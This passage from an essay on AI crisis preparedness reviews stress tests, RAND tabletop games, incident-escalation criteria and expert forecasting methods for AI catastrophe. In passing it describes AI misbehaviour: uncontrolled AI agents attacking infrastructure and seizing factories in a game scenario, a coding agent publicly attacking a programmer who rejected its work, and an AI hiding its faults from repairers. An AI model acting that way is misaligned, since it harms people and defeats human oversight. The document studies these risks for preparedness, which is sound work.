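Earlier tests are a good guide to how this one may work. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes how participants receive a hypothetical disruption, model its effects, provide data and attend workshops on their response. The 2022 test covered corrupted data in a retail payment system, and the 2024 test covered disruption to services that financial firms provide to one another. The 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the industry rehearsed a similar failure in October.

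The 2022 test found that firms had to prepare to soften the harm, for example by giving customers credit, as well as to find another way of making the payment. In the payments crisis, shops could keep people from going hungry by letting them buy food on credit, even while every account stays frozen. An author who thinks of the crisis as a broken payment system could miss this, because they will tend to look for ways to repair the system.

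The 2022 test changed the firms' plans, and the committee also used the results to revise its "impact tolerance" for payments, the point at which it considers a disruption intolerable.

The test could be less effective for AI crises because participation is voluntary and the Bank invites companies it does not regulate only as observers and advisers. In the payments crisis, the supplier of the AI model would be the most important participant, because only its engineers could say how long a repair would take. The Treasury can bring important suppliers under the financial regulators' supervision, but as of April it had not done so for any company.

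The 2027 test also differs from what the Treasury Committee asked for, as it covers disrupted services, whereas the committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks. Trading agents could cause a market crash even if every computer worked as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's concern that agents at different institutions will respond similarly to the same information. For now, the Bank is studying that danger with simulations, and a system-wide exercise on AI is only a possibility.

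### Rehearsing the day after

RAND, where Herman Kahn developed scenario planning, now runs "Day After" games, which are tabletop exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. They last two hours and need no preparation, so busy officials can take part. Girven, who works on the games, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 of them with nine scenarios, and that the purpose was to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

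*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game. The players act as senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts.

In the first turn, the players learn of a huge cyber attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

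The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down computer networks. They could not do both, and they had to choose before they knew who was responsible. A reader of a story that began with AI agents escaping from a laboratory would never face this dilemma, because they would already know the attacker was an AI.

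All four groups wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but they did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. Players in one group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. In two groups, players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the threat was serious enough to justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

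The players also identified some measures that would work no matter who was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These are probably the most useful suggestions for a government that has to prepare now.

Smith and colleagues particularly emphasize the need to identify an attacker quickly. This is less surprising given that RAND's designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity. The conflict between the possible responses is stronger evidence, although the designers also supplied some of the options that players discussed. RAND plans to run the game again and may give players the ability to identify the attacker quickly. That would be a much better test of whether the ability is worth paying for, because people in a crisis will ask for many things that turn out not to help.

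RAND has also run a biological scenario ten times with a total of 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help in any pandemic.

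In RAND's games, the second turn follows the prepared script whatever the players decide. This keeps the games short and easy to compare, but prevents them from showing whether a decision would have worked. Intelligence Rising, a longer game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed, gives the players more influence over events.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the game, in which four teams represent two countries and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator works out the combined results of these choices and updates each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

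The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. An expert in elicitation interviewed the three senior facilitators, who recalled that races between the teams were destabilising, that players often negotiated international agreements which then came under strain, and that cyber security and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These findings are useful as hypotheses but weak as evidence about the world. The game starts the players in a race, so its rules partly determine how much trouble racing causes. The facilitators were also recalling games they had run themselves, sometimes years earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game mainly to teach people about AI, and it may be better suited to that.

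In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyber attack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios, where Curi works, that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

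These rehearsals seem to be about the political reaction as much as the disaster. The planners expected Democrats in Congress to try to shut down AI quickly, and they spent much of their effort educating members of Congress and preparing to influence the laws that would follow.

A company can reasonably prepare for that, and badly written emergency laws could do harm. But a company that does well in such a rehearsal may still be unable to tell a hospital whether its AI system is safe to switch back on. Neither company appears to have published who took part, what the rules were or what it learned, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises covered such questions. The companies could follow the Bank of England, which publishes general findings from its tests.

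### Testing the rules against real incidents

A government also needs rules for deciding when an incident is serious enough to involve other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops a flowchart of eight criteria and tests it on ten real or alleged incidents.

An official using the flowchart first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the rules cover it. Some events then go straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed yet. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a developer's loss of control over its AI. In other cases, the official looks for related incidents and rates the severity of the harm on a five-point scale. The official also asks whether the harm has crossed borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that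 other systems share.

Gomez and colleagues considered what evidence officials would have had at different times. Each incident was escalated for international coordination, led to an alert, or was discarded.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of an image generator made sexualised deepfakes, including of children | Escalate |
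| Researchers found an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Many chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot that may not have involved AI | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
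| A company allegedly failed to report a violent user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for propaganda made with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues then changed some of the details, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to find out when the result would be different. This is clearest when only one detail changes at a time, because any difference in the result must then come from that detail. But they do not list the result of each variation, so readers cannot see exactly when the result changes.

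The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. They were harder to apply to harm that built up from many small incidents. At its peak, the image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The case met the criteria only because they allow officials to assess related incidents together.

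To escalate an incident on the basis of severity, officials have to rate it at least 4 out of 5. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm met this threshold, even though neither reached 4 in any single category of harm. They seem to have relied on their own judgement where the criteria were supposed to settle the matter, and other assessors might have decided differently.

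A more basic problem with existing laws is that most of their rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer might discover the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the model. International health rules are stricter and require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

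The numerical thresholds also affect whether an incident qualifies. EU rules for financial firms use several measures, including whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours. The payments crisis would pass both within two days. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so ten days of unpaid wages might not qualify.

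Real incidents have an advantage over invented ones because nobody can dismiss them as implausible. But the kind of AI crisis planners fear most has not happened yet. Rules that can deal with these ten incidents might still fail in a crisis that develops in hours and disables the systems officials use to report it. Gomez and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises with a wider group of people, which could test this.

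### Warnings that nobody acted on

Some exercises have exposed a serious weakness that the authorities then did not fix. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days responding to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that sent water over the levees of New Orleans and forced more than a million people from their homes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency later postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. Plans for moving people out of the flooded city were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months after the exercise, and well over a thousand people died.

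In October 2016, Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated the peak of a severe influenza pandemic, with more than 900 people taking part over three days. It showed that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient. For example, social care had little capacity to take in patients from overcrowded hospitals. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, but officials had fully acted on fewer than half of them when COVID-19 arrived. They had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

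Cygnus was based on the same assumptions as Britain's other influenza plans. But in February 2016, health officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. Participants raised the need for better contact tracing and more work on quarantine, both of which became urgent in 2020. So the country was unprepared for the COVID-19 pandemic even though some officials had imagined a much more similar crisis.

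These discouraging examples are not a fair sample, because people remember Pam and Cygnus for the disasters that followed. When an exercise leads to a repair and the next emergency does less damage, there is usually no inquiry and few people hear about it. A finding from the Bank of England's 2022 test did change policy, probably because the committee that received the results could also revise the standard.

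Organisers could make repairs more likely by deciding before the exercise who will be responsible for acting on the findings, and by setting aside money for the work. They could also repeat the exercise a year later, because officials who expect to face the same failure again in front of colleagues have a good reason to fix it.

### Can an exercise reveal more than its designers imagined?

An exercise can reveal problems its designers did not think of, although critics sometimes object that it cannot. Some of RAND's players, for example, questioned whether their communications would still work. A reverse stress test also relies less on its designers, because they only choose the harm and can leave others to look for causes. A separate red team can help too, particularly if its members do not work for the people who wrote the plan.

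A stress test can still miss assumptions that all its participants share. If everyone assumes that the AI supplier will cooperate, for example, nobody will test what happens if it goes bankrupt or its government forbids it to help. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting people with different experience and changing the scenario each time, perhaps by taking a different factor from the systems map. A written scenario is even more limited by its author's blind spots, since nobody else acts in it.

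It is also hard to learn much from a single run. One failure proves that a plan can fail, but one success is only weak evidence that it works. If a plan would fail in half of all runs, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while four independent runs have only about a 6% chance. Even if the plan succeeded in all four, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

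These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, which requires different players who have not heard about earlier games. Organisers also learn little about other crises by repeating one scenario. Finding the same weakness in several different scenarios is probably more valuable. RAND's players wanted faster analysis of AI threats both in the game about rogue agents and in a very different one about a race with China to build human-level AI. This agreement would be more convincing if separate teams had designed the two games.

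As with simulated runs of a cross-impact table, the share of runs in which a plan fails is not the probability of a disaster. The players start from a faulty update that has already happened, so they cannot find out how likely that update was.

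## How are experts asked for the probability of something that has never happened?

The systems map in the earlier example led to the question of how likely one faulty update is to stop both payments and power. To estimate that probability, planners have to ask people who understand the systems involved.

If the question is vague, each expert will probably imagine a different event. A better question specifies what has to happen, to how many people, where and by when. For example, what is the probability that, during 2027, one faulty update to an AI model will stop both wage payments and electricity for at least a million people in Britain for ten days? Experts may still give different answers, but they will all be estimating the probability of the same event.

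### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s so that experts could learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person in the room. A typical study works like this:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same question and background evidence.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The coordinator shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
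4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their estimates.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers settle, the coordinator combines them.

Suppose four experts put the chance of the double failure at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The expert who said 10% may know that payment firms and grid operators use the same model. The one who said 0.01% may know that grid operators test every update offline before installing it. Each should revise their estimate after reading the other's reasons. But people also move towards the group because they dislike standing out, so closer estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

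IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi process. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for AI. The experts first investigate the evidence and make private estimates. They then hold a structured discussion of the questions on which they disagree most and make a second private estimate. The coordinator aggregates the results. The experts don't have to reach consensus or change their estimates.

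For each question, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The fourth number, the expert's confidence in the range, lets analysts convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level, but the conversion can give impossible values for rare events. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 5% and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, an analyst can stretch each side by 90/60, or 1.5 times, but this gives −0.25% to 6.5%, and a probability can't be negative. Stretching the ratios between the best guess and each bound instead, by raising them to the power of 1.5, gives 0.25% to 7.9%, which is at least possible.

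The method also takes a lot of time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a project with nine cybersecurity experts. One ransomware model alone had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 questions, or 200 numbers, per expert in each round, so the researchers skipped factors that already had a probability of at least 85%. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models fill every role in a Delphi study, but such panels have the same weaknesses as the simulated experts discussed earlier.

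### Weighting experts by their test results

Delphi and IDEA studies usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The coordinator knows the answers but the experts do not. For the payments crisis, one question might be how many minutes a particular bank's longest outage lasted last year.

For each quantity, the experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

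Let pᵢ be those expected shares and sᵢ the shares the expert actually gets over N questions. The mismatch is:

I = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts estimate it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. To get the expert's weight, they multiply this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

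In an invented example, Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions. Anna's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, so her calibration score is about 0.83. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers fall outside ranges he thought would contain nine in ten, and his score is about 0.002. Even if Ben's ranges were twice as informative as Anna's, she would get roughly 230 times his weight.

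Using test questions to judge experts is a good way to stop a confident but careless one from dominating. It suits quantities such as how long engineers would need to restore an old version of a model, because past repairs provide the questions. An unprecedented crisis has no close equivalents to draw questions from, and someone who judges ordinary outages well may have no special insight into whether an AI system would hide its faults from the people repairing it.

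Checking very small probabilities takes many questions, even when the questions are suitable. Suppose an expert regularly gives events a 0.1% chance. To rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that such events happen 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 300 independent cases in which the event did not occur.

Ordinary accuracy scores are not much help either. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is 1%, always forecasting 1% gives an expected score of 0.0099, and always forecasting 0% gives 0.0100. The 0% forecast is almost as good on average, and it scores better in any year without a crisis. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are also poorly suited to extreme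 risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether debate or a good forecasting record could settle such disagreements. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate predictions.

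Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so general pessimism may explain some of the disagreement.

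*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants later blamed the format in comments on the institute's announcement. They had exchanged written notes with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

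But a smaller project had much the same result. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side changed its estimate much.

New evidence may narrow disagreement between forecasters more than debate does. In 2025, forecasters estimated biological risks before and after learning the results of a randomised trial that tested whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. Their estimates were much closer together afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. However, they saw one another's forecasts when they learned the results, so some may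 simply have moved towards the group.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

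The evidence that the experts were also right to worry more about extinction is weak, because the four benchmarks all measured the same fast-moving technology and rapid progress does not have to end in catastrophe. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, since both were too optimistic about green technology. The institute also found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Planners who weighted participants by their scores would therefore still not have known whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists.

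### How the averaging rule can decide the answer

When experts remain far apart, the way a coordinator combines their estimates matters a great deal. The four estimates of the double failure were 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Three reasonable rules give very different results:

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.8% |
| Median | 0.55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the coordinator converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the four odds together and takes the fourth root. This gives odds of about 1 to 307, or a probability of 0.32%. If the double failure would cost £100 billion, the same four estimates give an expected annual loss of about £2.8 billion under the arithmetic mean and £325 million under the geometric mean.

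The case for the arithmetic mean is that one expert may understand the situation correctly while the others do not. If a planner thinks each of the four is equally likely to be that person, then by the laws of probability the planner's own estimate must be the average of theirs. If one of the four estimates is 10%, that average can't be below 2.5%.

The geometric mean makes more sense if all four experts are judging the same evidence and each is wrong by some random factor. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low then roughly cancel out. The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the coordinator averages before or after new evidence arrives. If news triples every expert's odds of the double failure, the mean triples too. With the arithmetic mean, averaging before the news and then tripling the odds gives 7.9%, while averaging after the news gives 7.1%.

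The arithmetic mean is sensitive to very high estimates, and the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low ones. The highest estimate contributes 90% of the arithmetic mean, so one expert who carelessly overestimates the risk can dominate it. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.01% to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 0.018%. If one expert said the event was impossible, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other estimates.

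A few extreme forecasts, high or low, have little effect on the median. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, but the scored questions were mostly about ordinary developments over a few years. A median can also hide the views of a well-informed minority.

Experts on AI crises often disagree about how the world works, not just about how to interpret shared evidence. This favours using the arithmetic mean of their estimates to decide how much to spend, as long as someone has examined the reasons for the highest estimate. Coordinators should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see the answers, and publish every estimate so that others can apply a different rule.

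### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi to compare 24 AI risks, from discrimination to the loss of human control. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

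For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe level, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*.

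The experts answered once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the four highest-rated of the five risks with the greatest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
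|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |

False information was the fifth, at 12.8% under business as usual. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

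These probabilities are very high. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, roughly 2,000 times the 1-in-100,000 minimum for inclusion in Britain's risk register. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk this large would be intolerable under many safety frameworks.

The probabilities can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, and competition between companies could make it more likely. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the experts had the same few disasters in mind for every category, the overall chance could be little higher than 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for an overall probability.

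Many of these catastrophes may not be crises in the sense emergency planners use. One expert thought that, even with mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, a steady loss of that size would reach $100 billion without any sudden event. Other experts may have added up losses differently or been thinking about democracy or privacy instead of money.

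The description of mitigations was also brief, so some experts may have imagined modest company policies and others strict laws. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a rough sign of optimism about prevention, and a government could not use it to estimate the benefit of any particular measure.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the estimates changed between rounds. This is a significant omission, because such changes are the main difference between Delphi and an ordinary survey. The feedback may have added little if the experts hardly changed their answers, and if they changed them a lot, readers would want to know whether new arguments or the average had persuaded them. The study's data are public, so other researchers may be able to find out.

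At the end, the experts still disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks without precedent, such as AI pursuing its own goals. They agreed much more about who was exposed and who should act. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They thought the most vulnerable sectors were information, finance and national security.

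When the researchers asked every expert to choose the three risks that most concerned them, the ranking differed somewhat from the one based on expected severity. Weapons and cyber attacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was only twentieth by expected severity. Planners therefore need separate questions to find out what people fear and what could do the most damage.

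### Forecasts that depend on something else

A single probability can hide a disagreement about the future of AI. Two experts may agree that very capable AI would be dangerous but disagree about whether anyone will build it by 2030. Researchers can separate these issues with conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if someone did build it by then.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a three-year survey that uses such questions. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. Forecasters considered a global catastrophe that AI causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical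 tasks. These are the median experts' estimates:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A planner can combine these estimates into one probability by multiplying each by the chance of its scenario and adding the results. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the probability for 2050 would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%. A planner who disagreed about the pace of AI could change the 30% and 70% and keep the experts' other judgements.

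The scenario weights need as much care as the forecasts. In an earlier LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would eventually judge progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. But someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a third of the panel to call it moderate. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

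A conditional forecast also does not measure cause and effect directly. The median estimate for 2050 is five times higher with rapid progress, but a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more international tension, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove all the extra risk.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts, then. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyber attack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, much as in the payments crisis.

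Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it ever occurred, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a probability of roughly 16% that it happens by then. In the Delphi study, experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, even though "catastrophic" required a million deaths rather than 50 deaths. The financial threshold was the same.

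This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method greatly affects the answer. LEAP asked about a single event and reported medians. The Delphi study allowed slow and intangible harms and reported means, which a few high estimates can pull up. The two panels also had different members.

The exact wording of a question can matter just as much when judging whether a forecast came true. LEAP's median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

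Conditional questions can also show which warning signs and safeguards experts consider important. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

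Most participants did not expect AI to pass the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already passed it by April 2025. That should have surprised anyone who held both the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates. They could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. This is only a rough check, since the two medians can come from different people. Because o3 had already passed the test, the 0.3% estimate was out of date when the institute published it.

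The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. In another scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. This answer is more useful to a government than a bare estimate of 0.3%, because it identifies measures that experts expect to help. Their view of how much the measures would help is still an untested opinion.

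### Who answers, and how people handle tiny numbers

The people who agree to take part may not represent their field. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The Delphi study accepted volunteers, and only 20% of the people invited by the researchers or their contacts completed the survey.

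The result can depend on which experts respond. Suppose 20 of 100 experts put a risk at 10% and the other 80 put it at 0.1%. Their average estimate is about 2.1%. If 40% of the first group reply but only 10% of the second do, the panel has eight experts from each group and an average estimate of about 5.1%.

Coordinators can reduce this problem by drawing names at random from a defined list, such as everyone who has published on a subject, and by paying participants enough that they finish. They should also report how many people refused or dropped out. Adding forecasters from outside the field is useful if the report shows their answers separately. A single average for the 2022 tournament would have hidden the disagreement about AI.

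Even a representative panel has trouble estimating very small probabilities. People often treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight, as the institute notes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Random mistakes also push estimates upwards. If the true chance is 0.1%, an expert can easily guess several points too high but can't guess more than 0.1 percentage points too low.

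Analysts can try to correct experts' forecasts afterwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to zero or one. One way to correct for this is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. A power of 1.5 turns an estimate of 1% into about 0.1%, and a power of 2 turns it into 0.01%. Analysts have to choose the power using forecasts whose outcomes are known, so for AI catastrophes the correction could easily add more error than it removes.

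Before asking experts for a number, a coordinator should probably ask whether the event is more or less likely than familiar ones, such as a 1-in-200-year flood. Breaking the event into steps also helps, because experts can judge the chance of a faulty update and the chance that the backups share the fault more easily than a tiny overall probability. The steps should be few and plainly described, since vivid detail can make a story seem more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy.

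The format of the question can have an even larger effect. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, 912 American college graduates gave a median answer of a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. The researchers later asked people from the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

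This looks like anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. Asking for a percentage may lead people to answer between 1 and 99, while the lightning example leads them towards a very small number. It isn't clear that either answer is the public's real opinion. Experts who have already thought about the question would probably be less affected, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would give the same answer both ways.

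Anchoring could also have affected the 2026 Delphi study. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, which is close to the study's highest estimates for catastrophe. This can't explain all the results, because the averages differed from one risk to another. The researchers also filled in the experts' previous answers at the start of each new round, which saved time but may have encouraged the experts to keep them.

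A coordinator can test how much the format matters by asking a random half of the panel for percentages and the other half for "1 in X", or by varying the number of severity levels between the halves. If the halves give similar answers, the estimate deserves more trust. If one half answers 1% and the other 1 in 100,000, the coordinator should publish both, because averaging them would hide that the experts have no stable estimate.

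## Can narratives and probabilities be joined without one distorting the other?

To estimate the total risk from AI, analysts need a list of possible events to assign probabilities to. The list is incomplete, and the total treats any event that nobody has thought of as if its probability were zero. Without the systems map, for example, planners might never have thought of the double failure of payments and power.

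In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues compare AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Without a similar list of harms for AI, people may assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

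Touzet and colleagues point out that scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh one risk against another, however many are written. They also warn that researchers tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure, such as an AI model's test scores. The wish for a number can therefore push people towards the wrong scenario, and a vivid scenario can also lead them to overestimate its probability.

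### Dark speculation

To avoid both problems, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one organisation should write the narratives and another group should price them. They call the process dark speculation:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
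3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates.
5. It publishes the narrative and the results.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the cycle starts again.

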